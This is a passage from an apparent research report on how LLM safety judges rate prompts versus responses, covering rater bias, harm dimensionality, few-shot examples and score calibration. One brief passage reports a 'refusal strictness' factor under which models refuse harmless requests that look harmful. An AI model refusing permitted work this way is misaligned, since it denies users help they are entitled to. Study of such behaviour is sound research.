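Judges' severity did not carry over from one set of essays to another, which is the most relevant result for comparing prompts with responses. From the Brazilian essays to the American ones, severity shifted by between −0.84 and +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores. The two sets differed in language, genre and scoring rules, so the cause is unclear. But asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones changed severity by almost as much on the same essays. Prompts and responses differ in genre, length and usually the judge's instructions, so severity estimated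 on prompts is a poor guide to severity on responses.

### Errors in the human reference

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses a many-facet Rasch model to separate the quality of AI outputs from two tendencies of human raters, severity and *centrality* (avoiding the ends of the scale).

Suppose a strict annotator labels all the prompts in a dataset and a lenient one labels all the responses. The responses will look milder even if they are equally harmful. If both annotators also label some of the same texts, a latent-variable model can estimate how much stricter one is than the other and adjust for it. Without shared texts, the model cannot separate the difference between the annotators from any difference between prompts and responses.

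The correction also fails if every annotator changes standards between roles. Estimating a separate severity for each annotator in each role would show who changes more than others, but it could not distinguish the average change from a real difference in harm. The same problem arises when all judges shift together.

An uncorrected change in the annotators' standards can hide DIF in a judge or make it appear where none exists. In the table, a shift is the threshold for responses minus the threshold for prompts, so a positive shift means leniency toward responses. The figures are invented and assume the labels have no other errors.

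| Judge's real shift | Annotators' shift | Judge's apparent shift after matching on labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

In the third row, a response has to be 0.6 units more harmful than a prompt to get the same label. The judge treats both roles alike, so it flags more of these responses than of their matched prompts and looks too strict.

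Centrality, the tendency of annotators to avoid extreme labels, can be mistaken for a difference in the judge's sharpness. If annotators use the extreme labels more sparingly for responses than for prompts, the responses they label "high" will be very harmful and those they label "safe" will be very mild. A judge that measures harm the same way in both would then appear to separate harmful from safe texts better in responses.

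Human standards do change in this way. A 2022 study by Sachdeva and others, cited by Sachdeva and Boudol, found that annotators rated comments differently when the comments targeted a group they belonged to. The result about Muslims could therefore mean that the language models are oversensitive to hostility toward Muslims, or that the human annotators underrated it. A scale built from those annotators' ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations.

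Annotators may not share the same scale. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* presents a model that sorts annotators into groups with similar views of racism and gives each text a separate severity score for each group. A majority label would blend these views. If one group labelled most of the prompts and another labelled most of the responses, the same label would mean different things for prompts and responses.

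Random errors are a separate problem, and Sunkavalli found a practical check for them. On the Brazilian essays, judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human reference and the strongest fifth an average of 216 points below it. The judges may be avoiding extreme scores, but errors in the human scores could produce the same pattern, because the highest human scores are often too high and the lowest too low.

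Each American essay had two human scores. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first rater's score and measured the judges against the second rater, whose errors were unrelated to the grouping. The pattern appeared again in two of the four essay sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

A version of this check would suit safety labels. The analyst matches prompts and responses on the first annotator's label, then runs the DIF test on the second annotator as if they were the judge. If prompts with a given label are more harmful than responses with the same label, the second annotator will also flag them more often. The judge's odds ratio is therefore evidence of a difference between roles only to the extent that it exceeds the second annotator's. The 571 conversations that two people labelled for Microsoft could support this comparison. The comparison would not detect a change in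 standards between prompts and responses that both annotators share.

### Whether harm has one dimension

The tests of equal measurement described so far mostly compare texts at the same level of θ. Two psychometric studies of safety benchmarks suggest that "safety" may be too broad to measure as a single quantity.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study with the UK AI Security Institute, collected the answers of 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks. It estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for common factors among the 134 models with complete scores. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, while three factors explained 77% and fitted well (CFI = 0.97).

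The researchers call the first factor *refusal strictness*. Models that score well on it refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless requests that look harmful. The second factor, *truthfulness*, is almost uncorrelated with the first (0.01). The third, *contextual harm*, has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

The case against a single factor is stronger than the case for exactly these three. Truthfulness and contextual harm each rest on only two benchmarks, and one version of the test for the number of factors indicated two. The two contextual harm benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are also the only ones in the set that score answers by searching for particular strings of text, so that factor could reflect the scoring method as well as the models' behavior.

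Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found more than one dimension within a single benchmark, HarmBench. They analyzed the results of 81 models on 398 requests and tested how well different statistical models predicted held-out results. A model with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests with added context and copyright requests had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the best one-dimensional model.

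Two language models judged the answers, so some of the extra dimensions could come from the judges. Copyright is a likely case, since Zhang found that the wording of a judge's instructions affected its verdicts most in that category.

Stewart and colleagues then tested for DIF between developers, comparing 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. When they matched models on overall score, the two companies' models still had different results on a handful of requests. Most of these differences disappeared when they matched on the score for the relevant type of request. They caution that real differences between developers could remain, and with so few models the test could easily miss them.

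The same thing could happen with text role. Imagine that harm has two parts, malicious intent and practical detail, and that a judge gives more weight to intent:

log odds(flag) = 1.5 × intent + 0.5 × detail − 2

The judge has a 73% chance of flagging a prompt with an intent score of 2 and a detail score of 0, and a 27% chance of flagging a response with those scores reversed. Both total 2, so an analyst who matched on the total would find severe DIF. Matching on intent and detail separately would remove the difference, because the judge applies the same formula to both texts. If the judge's instructions were to weigh intent and detail equally, its weights would still be wrong. The remedy would be to correct them, since a special threshold for responses would leave detail underweighted in both prompts and responses.

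In both studies, θ places a language model on a scale according to how it behaves, so neither study shows that harm in texts has several dimensions. Models could differ in both strictness and truthfulness even if harm in texts varied along only one dimension. The difficulty of a benchmark request doesn't measure its harm either. A request is difficult if many models fail to refuse it, which may be because it is cleverly disguised.

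Testing the dimensions of harm in texts would require several judges and several people to rate each text separately for intent, practical detail and seriousness. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus has ratings of this kind, but only for social media comments. With similar ratings for prompts and responses, an analyst could first check whether one dimension is enough for each type of text, then match prompts with responses on as many dimensions as the data support.

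## Why a few worked examples do not remove the difference

Adding few-shot examples, a handful of labelled cases, to a judge's instructions had almost no benefit in the only direct test on prompts and responses. Developers often try to correct judges this way. The method requires no training and no new policy, and showing correctly labelled responses to a judge that misreads harm in responses seems likely to help. Research on how models use examples suggests several reasons why the benefit was so small.

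### Two added examples in Microsoft's study

Hu and colleagues tried adding worked examples to the instructions of both judges in their paired study. The instructions already contained Microsoft's public examples. The researchers added a pair of texts from their own corpus, one safe and one unsafe. They tried three pairs of prompts and three pairs of responses, and both judges rated all the prompts and responses again with each pair.

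GPT-5's macro F1 on responses rose from 0.356 to an average of 0.378 with examples taken from prompts and 0.379 with examples taken from responses. Its score on prompts stayed at about 0.74. DeepSeek's macro F1 on responses also rose slightly, but its F1 for separating harmful responses from safe ones fell from 0.352 to 0.311 and 0.304, respectively.

Even the small gains in macro F1 are mostly due to chance in rare classes. Seven High responses determine a quarter of the score, and only one of them is High for violence. Neither judge rated that response correctly without examples, but both did with two of the three pairs of example responses. Recalculating the scores from the appendix shows that this response accounts for about 0.017 of GPT-5's 0.023 gain from response examples, and 0.024 of DeepSeek's 0.026 gain. The appendix also lists the same number of texts with and without examples,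 so the researchers evidently scored the example texts too, which a judge could get right by copying the label.

Recall and the false flag rate make the results clearer. The table shows averages over the three pairs, including d′, which measures how well a judge separates harmful from safe text. The false flag rates and d′ were calculated for this report from the published tables.

| Judge and added examples | Recall, prompts / responses | False flags, prompts / responses | d′, prompts / responses |
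|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, none | 91.7% / 47.9% | 4.1% / 4.8% | 3.12 / 1.61 |
| GPT-5, from prompts | 91.8% / 49.8% | 4.1% / 4.2% | 3.13 / 1.72 |
| GPT-5, from responses | 92.2% / 51.8% | 4.5% / 5.2% | 3.12 / 1.67 |
| DeepSeek, none | 86.3% / 32.2% | 5.3% / 1.5% | 2.71 / 1.70 |
| DeepSeek, from prompts | 86.4% / 29.9% | 4.8% / 1.9% | 2.76 / 1.55 |
| DeepSeek, from responses | 86.9% / 33.1% | 5.1% / 2.6% | 2.76 / 1.51 |

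GPT-5's recall gap between prompts and responses narrowed from 44 points to 42 and 40 in the two conditions with examples. DeepSeek's gap in d′ widened. For both judges, d′ on responses was slightly higher with examples taken from prompts than with examples taken from responses. We would expect the opposite if the examples taught the judges something specific to responses.

Results varied widely between pairs of examples, which the averages don't show. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 233 safe responses without added examples, and between about 178 and 291 with them, depending on the pair. One pair made GPT-5 more likely to identify hate in both harmful and harmless responses. With that pair, it correctly rated 27 of 35 mildly hateful responses, up from 18, but its false flags for hate rose from 49 to 79.

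Two examples are a weak test of whether worked examples help, because the scale has three harmful levels in each of four categories, and one unsafe text usually illustrates only one of those twelve combinations. The trial is good evidence that adding two examples to an already detailed rubric does little, but it doesn't show whether 20 or 200 would do more.

### How the mix of labels affects a judge

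Examples affect a model's output in ways other than illustrating a rule. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favored whichever label was most common among its examples. They proposed *contextual calibration*, which measures a model's preference between labels on an input with no content, then corrects for that preference. In 2022, Min and colleagues found that the mix of labels influenced a model's output more than whether the labels were correct.

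Later work has found limits to both results. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six small models eight examples of a simple task, such as deciding whether a description fits a dog or a cat. When all eight examples were labeled "cat", the models recognized at most 12% of the dogs, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Calibration left a gap of 40 percentage points. These were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. In one chat model, using the normal chat format reduced the gap to 18 points. Safety judges are usually chat models, so the effect would probably be smaller for them, but a set of examples with only one label is still a poor choice.

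Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested whether the mix of labels in its examples affects a language model acting as a judge. The task had little to do with safety. One model answered questions about short videos, and a small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared each answer with a reference answer and accepted or rejected it. The judge's instructions contained four examples, of which one, two or three were labeled "accept".

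The researchers kept the answers fixed, so that only the examples could change the verdicts. They used 200 answers each from the NExT-QA and MSVD-QA datasets. Two people also judged every answer, and another language model settled their disagreements. People accepted 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers and 63.5% of the MSVD-QA answers.

The table compares the judge's acceptance rates and gives d′ and the criterion c, both calculated here from the published error counts. In this task, c is how much evidence of correctness an answer needs for the judge to accept it, so a lower c means a more lenient judge.

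| Examples labelled "accept" | NExT-QA: accepted | d′ | c | MSVD-QA: accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 0.93 | −0.16 | 64.0% | 0.91 | −0.26 |
| 2 of 4, first set | 55.5% | 0.43 | −0.11 | 61.5% | 0.56 | −0.23 |
| 2 of 4, second set | 55.0% | 0.78 | −0.08 | 66.0% | 0.95 | −0.32 |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 0.84 | −1.12 | 83.0% | 0.71 | −0.91 |

With mostly positive examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points higher than people's on NExT-QA and 19.5 points higher on MSVD-QA. On NExT-QA, it wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected only 7. Its d′ stayed within the range of the other sets, so the examples changed how lenient the judge was but had no clear effect on its ability to tell good answers from bad ones, which d′ measures.

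When most of the examples were negative, there was no matching fall in acceptance. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept answers, so positive examples strengthen that tendency while negative examples only cancel it. This explanation is uncertain because, with balanced examples on NExT-QA, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did, which a tendency to accept would not predict. The researchers did not record the judge's scores for "yes" and "no", which would have tested the explanation directly.

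The evidence for the asymmetry also comes from only one set of examples in each direction. The mostly positive set had more questions than usual about the order of events and fewer about causes. The researchers argue that this could not produce so large a jump, because the judge's acceptance rate varied by only about 9 points between types of question. Still, a second positive set with the usual mix of questions would have made the evidence more convincing.

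In a separate comparison, which example the instructions contained mattered more than whether they contained one. Acceptance on the full NExT-QA test set ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% across five different examples. A researcher who tried only the best one would have reported a gain of 16.1 points over no examples, but the average gain was 5.9 points and was not statistically significant. Some of this variation came from the answers, because the model that wrote them saw the example too. The researchers recommend balancing the labels and averaging over at least four sets of examples.

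Unbalanced labels cannot explain the Microsoft result, because every added pair had one safe and one unsafe text. They could affect a safety judge if a developer illustrates a harm policy mainly with harmful cases, although nobody has tested whether the judge would then flag too much. Examples can move a judge's criterion a long way without improving its sensitivity, which matters when comparing its results on prompts and responses.

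### What a common shift can and cannot change

Suppose that adding examples raises the log odds of a flag by the same amount, s, for every text. In the model from earlier sections, where g is the text role, the log odds become

log odds(flag) = a_g(θ − b_g) + s = a_g(θ − [b_g − s/a_g])

The judge's discrimination a_g is unchanged, and its threshold falls from b_g to b_g − s/a_g. If discrimination is the same for prompts and responses, both thresholds fall by the same amount, so the difference between them does not change.

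The earlier judge has a discrimination of 1.5 and thresholds of 1.0 for prompts and 1.6 for responses. Examples that add 0.9 to the log odds lower these thresholds to 0.4 and 1.0. The judge then treats responses as it used to treat prompts, but it is also stricter on prompts. The table shows its chance of flagging a text before and after the shift. It also includes a judge whose threshold is 1.0 for both prompts and responses but whose discrimination is only 0.75 on responses.

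| Latent harm θ | Prompt | Response, higher threshold | Response, lower discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% → 35% | 8% → 18% | 32% → 54% |
| 1 | 50% → 71% | 29% → 50% | 50% → 71% |
| 2 | 82% → 92% | 65% → 82% | 68% → 84% |
| 3 | 95% → 98% | 89% → 95% | 82% → 92% |

For the judge with the higher threshold, the odds of a flag are 2.46 times as high for a prompt as for an equally harmful response, both with and without the worked examples. Yet at θ = 3, the examples halve the gap between the two chances of a flag, from 6 percentage points to 3, because neither chance can exceed 100%. A developer who tested only very harmful texts might conclude that the examples had nearly fixed the problem.

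The result is worse when the judge is less discriminating on responses. Its thresholds start equal, but the shift moves each one by s divided by the discrimination, so the threshold falls to 0.4 for prompts and further, to −0.2, for responses. The judge catches more of the harmful responses but also flags more than half of the responses at θ = 0. Between θ = 0 and θ = 2, the log odds of flagging still rise by 3.0 for prompts and only 1.5 for responses.

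Examples taken from responses made GPT-5 slightly more likely to flag all four kinds of text. Its odds of flagging a text rose by about 7% for harmful prompts, 8% for safe prompts, 17% for harmful responses and 9% for safe responses, so a single shift common to all four describes the results fairly well.

DeepSeek is an exception. With the examples, its odds of flagging a safe response rose by about 70%, while its odds of flagging the other three kinds of text changed by roughly 5% or less. The examples therefore had an effect specific to responses, but an unhelpful one. The odds of a false flag had been 3.6 times as high for prompts as for responses, and this ratio fell to about 2.0 only because the judge wrongly flagged more responses.

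Worked examples can remove a difference between roles only if they change the judge's verdicts on responses differently from its verdicts on prompts, and in the right direction. If the judge also has trouble telling levels of harm apart in responses, the examples must improve its ability to do so.

Correcting a judge's bias can make it less sensitive to real differences. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) told judges to ignore citations when comparing two answers. Without such instructions, a worse answer with citations won up to 50.5% of the time. The strictest instructions reduced this to zero, but some instructions also made judges declare ties between answers of clearly different quality. A developer who tries to make a safety judge treat roles alike should likewise check that it still separates mild from serious harm in each role.

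### Trials in which a few examples helped

Dussert (2026) found that examples improved agreement with the reference labels for three of four judges. The study, *Who judges the judges?*, tested whether small models can check AI responses for legal compliance. The judges had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters and ran on a laptop. They answered four yes-or-no questions about each response on one of five criteria, such as privacy or resistance to prompt injection. Dussert wrote the questions and supplied the reference labels.

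Adding five labelled examples per criterion produced the following changes over 44 cases.

| Judge | Agreement without examples (49 cases) | Change with examples (44 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.8% | +11.8 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 71.9% | +8.3 points |
| Mistral 7B | 51.5% | +5.1 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 65.3% | −0.2 points |

Qwen3 gained 43.7 points on prompt injection and lost 30 points on human oversight, which its average does not show. Worked examples can therefore improve a judge's results on one subject and worsen them on another.

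These gains are encouraging but uncertain. Dussert estimates that the margin of error for a single criterion is close to 30 points, because each criterion has only about ten cases. Asking the four questions in a different order lowered Phi-4-mini's overall agreement by 11.2 points, more than the examples raised it. Mistral's agreement was the same in all three orders, so its smaller gain is harder to dismiss as instability. The examples may also overlap with the test cases. If the same 25 examples were used throughout and came from the 49 cases, many of them were also among the 44 tested, which would inflate the gains.

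Dussert's judges had more room to improve than Microsoft's. One fault was that they tended to answer "true", meaning compliant, even when their own written reasons described a violation. A few examples might correct this tendency, which is close to a common shift. GPT-5 started with a detailed rubric and rated prompts well, so its errors on responses are less likely to come from a general lack of understanding. Dussert's study also covers only responses, and examples that raise a judge's agreement on responses could raise it just as much on prompts, leaving the difference unchanged.

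One older trial reports results for queries and responses separately. In *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) added one example for each possible label to judges' instructions on 29 tasks. This had almost no effect on average. Agreement with people rose by 0.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 1.1% for Mixtral 8x7B, and fell by 1.4% for Llama 3 70B.

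Two of the tasks used a medical safety dataset. Judges rated the risk level of a user's query in one and classified the type of response in the other.

| Agreement with human labels | Query, without → with examples | Response, without → with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 39.7% → 46.7% | 5.6% → 8.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.1% → 23.9% | 5.6% → 10.2% |

The gap between queries and responses widened for Claude and narrowed slightly for Llama. This gap does not measure DIF, because the labels for queries and responses were different. The figures for responses were very low because a nurse had often chosen "not medical" where the models chose "non-serious". An example of each label did little to clear up this misunderstanding, though one would expect it to help. A correction fitted to the judges' verdicts afterward largely succeeded.

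### More examples, or examples chosen for each text

If two examples are simply too few, adding more should help. *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (2024) found that GPT-4o gave better and more consistent ratings as the number of examples grew. But it tested general answer quality, and some of the examples gave the judge reasons for the ratings as well as the ratings themselves.

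Content moderation offers closer evidence, although it involves social media posts rather than prompts or responses. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared judges given a written policy with judges given past moderation decisions as examples. They labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts themselves. They chose the examples at random, for being typical, or for being most relevant to the post being judged.

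On a random sample of 1,000 posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the full written policy and 0.59 with the best examples of past decisions. The examples roughly tripled its cost and running time. Only 2.7% of the posts were harmful, so the scores depend on about 27 posts and cannot show which method is slightly better. They do show that examples can convey roughly as much as a long policy.

Adding specific rules and exceptions to short label definitions also helped in the same study. It roughly halved how often the models flagged posts and raised F1 by up to 25%. A rule for when a historical account of torture counts as harmful might therefore help a judge of responses as much as several examples would.

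Unlike a shift common to all texts, choosing different examples for each text can change which texts the judge ranks as most harmful. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) asked models the same question about each post with and without five similar labelled examples. For one model, Jev, the examples improved both its yes-or-no decisions and its ranking of posts, which a change in strictness alone could not improve.

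Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, go further by having similar cases vote on the verdict. Their system, CaseLaw, summarizes a post while keeping its most suspicious phrases word for word, then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000. Each of these cases votes for its own label only if its similarity to the post passes a threshold set for that case. On posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu about hostility between men and women, CaseLaw was more accurate than judges with no examples, fixed examples or retrieved examples.

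The thresholds are relevant to text role because a library could contain both prompts and responses, and a response that resembles a harmful one only in its vocabulary would need to pass a higher threshold. But retrieval could also increase errors. If most cases in the library were harmful prompts, a refusal that names the user's request might match those prompts and be labeled harmful too. Searching only cases with the same role would prevent this if the library contained enough harmful responses, which are rare.

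The explanations given with examples may matter as well as the number of examples. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) found that judges with well-chosen examples could compete with models trained for the task. On noisy posts from the social network Mastodon, adding the reasons behind the labels made the judges more reliable and reduced false flags. Reasons might also help with safe responses that contain harm-related words, because the label "safe" alone does not show which feature of the text made it safe.

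These trials suggest that examples can help in general, but none of them compares prompts with responses, so they cannot show that more examples would close the gap between the two.

### Four explanations for the remaining gap

The number of examples alone does not predict success, although having too few is the simplest explanation for why the difference remains. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave small open models up to eight examples on eight classification tasks. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 40.6% to 78.4% at recognizing duplicate questions, but only from 66.4% to 66.8% at recognizing hate speech, although there was plenty of room to improve.

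That result fits the idea that judges have fixed priors about harm, which also limited how closely they followed new policies. Adding eight examples left 85% of the model's hate speech verdicts unchanged. Examples with reversed labels reduced its accuracy to 53.7%, so examples could change its verdicts, but not reliably to match the labels shown.

The paper's most striking figure is weaker evidence. Krishna Kumar reports that models never overrode the normal meaning of labels, based on finding no verdicts that matched both the true label and the reversed one. But with only two labels, no verdict from any model could match both.

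A third possibility is that the examples do not cover the features that cause errors. This explanation fits GPT-5's mistakes best. Most of the harmful responses it missed were educational text, but it also often flagged harmless educational text. Making the judge stricter would therefore reduce the misses but add false flags. Examples could correct both errors only by showing where a harmless explanation becomes a harmful one, and a single pair of texts can hardly do that.

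Errors in the human labels could also contribute to the measured gap that remains, although they would have to be very common to explain all of it. The worked examples can contain these errors too. If the only unsafe example is mislabeled, it can mislead the judge about what counts as harmful.

These explanations can all be partly true. Researchers could distinguish them by measuring how errors on each kind of response change as they add examples of only one kind.

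| Explanation | Expected result of adding examples of educational responses |
|---|---|
| Too few examples | Errors fall steadily on many kinds of response |
| Fixed prior views | Errors persist with the labels "safe" and "harmful" but fall with neutral labels |
| Uncovered features | Errors fall on educational responses and hardly change on others |
| Noisy labels | Errors persist mainly on texts about which careful annotators disagree |

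An experiment could give a judge 0, 2, 8 or 32 educational responses as examples, half harmful and half safe, then test it on new educational responses, on refusals that name the user's request, and on prompts. Each condition would need several different sets of examples, because results vary so much between sets. Several people should label every test text, and no example should be reused as a test text. Repeating the experiment with neutral labels would test whether the judge has fixed views of what "harmful" and "safe" mean.

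Microsoft's corpus is large enough for a first test of whether worked examples help. If the examples corrected 21 of GPT-5's 63 misses on educational responses and caused 5 new ones, McNemar's test would give χ² = (21 − 5)² / 26 ≈ 9.8, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. The corpus is too small to repeat the comparison at each severity level.

The test set should also contain educational prompts, such as a student's draft essay about torture. If the worked examples reduced errors equally on educational prompts and educational responses, they would have corrected a problem with genre. The overall gap between prompts and responses would then narrow because responses contain more educational text, even though the judge would still treat the two roles as before.

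## Corrections fitted separately for prompts and responses

Worked examples are meant to change how a judge reads a text. Developers can also leave the judge unchanged and adjust its scores afterward, with one correction for prompts and another for responses. If the judge applies a higher threshold to responses, a separate cut-off can correct for that, but it cannot restore a lost ability to tell harmful responses from harmless ones.

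### Moving the cut-off

Suppose a judge gives every text a harm score and flags scores above 1.5. Safe prompts average 0 and harmful prompts average 3, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The table compares these prompts with two invented sets of responses. In one set, every score is 0.8 lower, and in the other, the harmful responses average 1.6 instead of 3.

| | Average score, safe / harmful | Recall / false flag rate at 1.5 | New cut-off | Recall / false flag rate at new cut-off |
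|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 0 / 3 | 93% / 7% | – | – |
| Responses, lower scores | −0.8 / 2.2 | 76% / 1% | 0.7 | 93% / 7% |
| Responses, less separation | 0 / 1.6 | 54% / 7% | 0.1 | 93% / 46% |

A cut-off of 0.7 fully compensates for the lower scores. When the scores of harmful and safe responses overlap more, restoring recall means flagging almost half of the safe responses. If 3% of responses were harmful, the judge would then flag 28 harmful and 446 safe responses in every 1,000.

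A recalibration curve, which converts scores into probabilities, has the same limit. The probabilities are *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the texts given a probability of 0.8 are harmful. A curve that always rises keeps the texts in the same order, so it cannot separate a harmful response from a safe one with the same score. If 3% of responses were harmful, a judge that gave every response a 3% chance of being harmful would be calibrated but useless as a filter.

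Some evidence suggests that prompts and responses need different correction curves. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the average gap between guard models' confidence and their accuracy. For Llama Guard 3, the gap was 16.1% on prompts and 24.0% on responses. Contextual calibration, which corrects for a model's bias towards one label, measured on a blank input, reduced the gap on prompts to 15.4% but increased it on responses to 30.6%. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a constant, which cannot change any verdict at a 50% cut-off. It left the gap on prompts at 16.1% and reduced the gap on responses to 22.0%.

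One curve for all responses may still be too crude, because it would average over errors that differ with the prompt. When Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a single space, Llama Guard 3 gave these blank responses a 63% chance of being safe after safe prompts, but only 16% after unsafe ones.

### CaLLM and calibration within groups

*Multicalibration* requires scores to be calibrated within many groups at once, including groups that overlap. For every group g and score band I, it requires

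|E[(Y − f(X)) · g(X) · 1{f(X) ∈ I}]| ≤ α τ_g

Y is the human label (0 or 1), f(X) is the score, and g(X) is 1 for members of the group and 0 otherwise. The next term is 1 when the score falls in the band and 0 otherwise. The tolerance is α, and τ_g adjusts it for sampling noise.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) uses this idea to correct judges that choose the better of two answers. A judge that favors long answers, for instance, is overconfident in the longer answer, which is a calibration error on a group of comparisons. The method, CaLLM, works as follows:

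1. The judge states how confident it is that the first answer is better.
2. A language model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. CaLLM subtracts one embedding from the other and compresses the result to between 4 and 32 numbers.
3. An algorithm called MCGrad receives these numbers, the judge's confidence and human preferences for a calibration set. It fits small decision trees that find where the confidence is too high or too low, then corrects it.
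4. MCGrad repeats the process with the corrected scores, because a correction in one region can create errors in another. It stops when another round no longer improves predictions on held-out data.

CaLLM had the lowest calibration error in 11 of 14 tests. The tests used five datasets and covered three biases: the order of the answers, their length, and whether they came from the judge's own model family. One dataset could not be used to test family bias. CaLLM's median reductions were 64% for order, 60% for length and 46% for family, while no rival method exceeded 36% for any of the three. The judge's accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average.

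Some of this gain probably comes from new information. The decision trees use the embeddings and are trained on human labels, so they act partly as a second classifier. CaLLM could improve on a judge that discriminates poorly, while a curve based on the judge's score alone could not. But it needs a lot of data. The remaining error for answer order was 2.8% on a dataset of 73,900 comparisons and 13.4% on one of 709.

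The larger dataset contains safety-related prompts, but the researchers used its labels of which answer was more helpful, not which was safer, so none of the results measures harm.

### What the guarantee covers

CaLLM comes with a mathematical limit on the error that remains in each group. If the developer tells the algorithm which texts belong to a group, the limit in each score band is

remaining error ≤ α τ_g / P(g = 1, f(X) ∈ I)

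The denominator is the share of all texts in both the group and the score band, so the guarantee is weak for rare groups. For a group the developer doesn't name, the limit also depends on how well the embeddings capture the judge's errors or the group's membership. Developers can easily name groups based on text role, but they may not find it easy to name a group such as "educational responses about self-harm".

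The guarantee also assumes that the calibration data represent the texts the judge will rate later. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* warns that groups missing from those data may get no protection. If a team calibrated only on prompts, the trees could not learn a separate correction for responses and would apply the one for prompts. Responses from a new model could also get the wrong correction if their style differs from anything in the calibration data.

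A second theorem shows when the correction improves accuracy, but accuracy is a poor goal when harm is rare. In Microsoft's paired study, only 23% of GPT-5's flags on responses were correct. If the flag were the only information available, calibration would assign a flagged response a 23% probability of being harmful, so with a 50% cut-off the corrected judge would never flag a response. It would miss every harmful response, even though its accuracy on responses would rise from 93.8% to 97.1%.

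### Applying CaLLM to text roles

Nobody has published a test of CaLLM on prompts and responses. The researchers leave the scoring of single texts to future work, but MCGrad already handles single items. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report in *MCGrad* that Meta uses it on hundreds of models. A version for prompts and responses would take the judge's harm score, an embedding of the text, and the text's role as inputs. It would not need the judge's internal states, because CaLLM also worked with stated confidence and embeddings from a separate small model.

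The calibration set would need human labels for both prompts and responses, based on the same definition of harm. If annotators were more lenient toward responses, the correction would make the judge more lenient toward them too.

Finding enough harmful responses would be the hardest part. At the 3.66% rate in the data from Mishra and colleagues, a team would have to label about 820 random responses to find 30 harmful ones. If it then chose a cut-off that caught 27 of those 30, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 96%. Narrowing that range to between 86% and 93% would take about 300 harmful responses, which would mean labelling about 8,200 in total.

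Splitting the data by type of harm increases the uncertainty. Hu and colleagues had only 18 responses that people labelled harmful in the self-harm category, and GPT-5 flagged seven of them. The 95% interval for its recall runs from 20% to 61%, so a correction fitted to that category would be very imprecise.

MCGrad has a safeguard against fitting noise that also makes rare harms harder to correct. It creates a separate correction only if the texts involved have enough total weight, where a text with score f has weight f(1 − f). A text with a score of 3% has a weight of about 0.03, compared with 0.25 for a text at 50%, so MCGrad would need almost nine times as many responses at 3% as at 50% before it could correct them separately.

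A team could find harmful responses faster by labelling mostly those the judge flagged. It would then have to weight the sample to match the real mix of flagged and unflagged responses, and still label enough unflagged ones to estimate how much harm the judge misses.

### Correcting an overall harm rate

Sometimes a researcher only needs the share of texts that are harmful. A judge's flags include some harmful texts and some safe ones:

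flag rate = recall × harm rate + false flag rate × (1 − harm rate)

Rearranging this gives the harm rate:

harm rate = (flag rate − false flag rate) / (recall − false flag rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with recall and the false flag rate estimated from a human-labelled sample. The paper shows that the correction still works if the harm rate differs between the labelled sample and the new texts, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

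That condition fails when a researcher uses one pair of error rates for both prompts and responses. The table applies the formula to the flags on responses in Microsoft's study, using counts reconstructed from the published results.

| Estimated harm rate in responses | GPT-5 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Judge's flags, uncorrected | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| Corrected with error rates from prompts | 2.2% | −3.6% |
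| Corrected with error rates from both roles combined | 1.9% | −1.1% |

DeepSeek wrongly flagged 5.3% of safe prompts but flagged only 2.4% of all responses, so the formula subtracts more false flags than there are flags and gives impossible negative rates. GPT-5's figures look reasonable only because two errors partly cancel. Its recall is lower on responses than on prompts, which pulls the estimate down, while its false flag rate is slightly higher, which pushes the estimate up. Correcting with error rates measured on the same responses would give 2.9% for both judges by construction.

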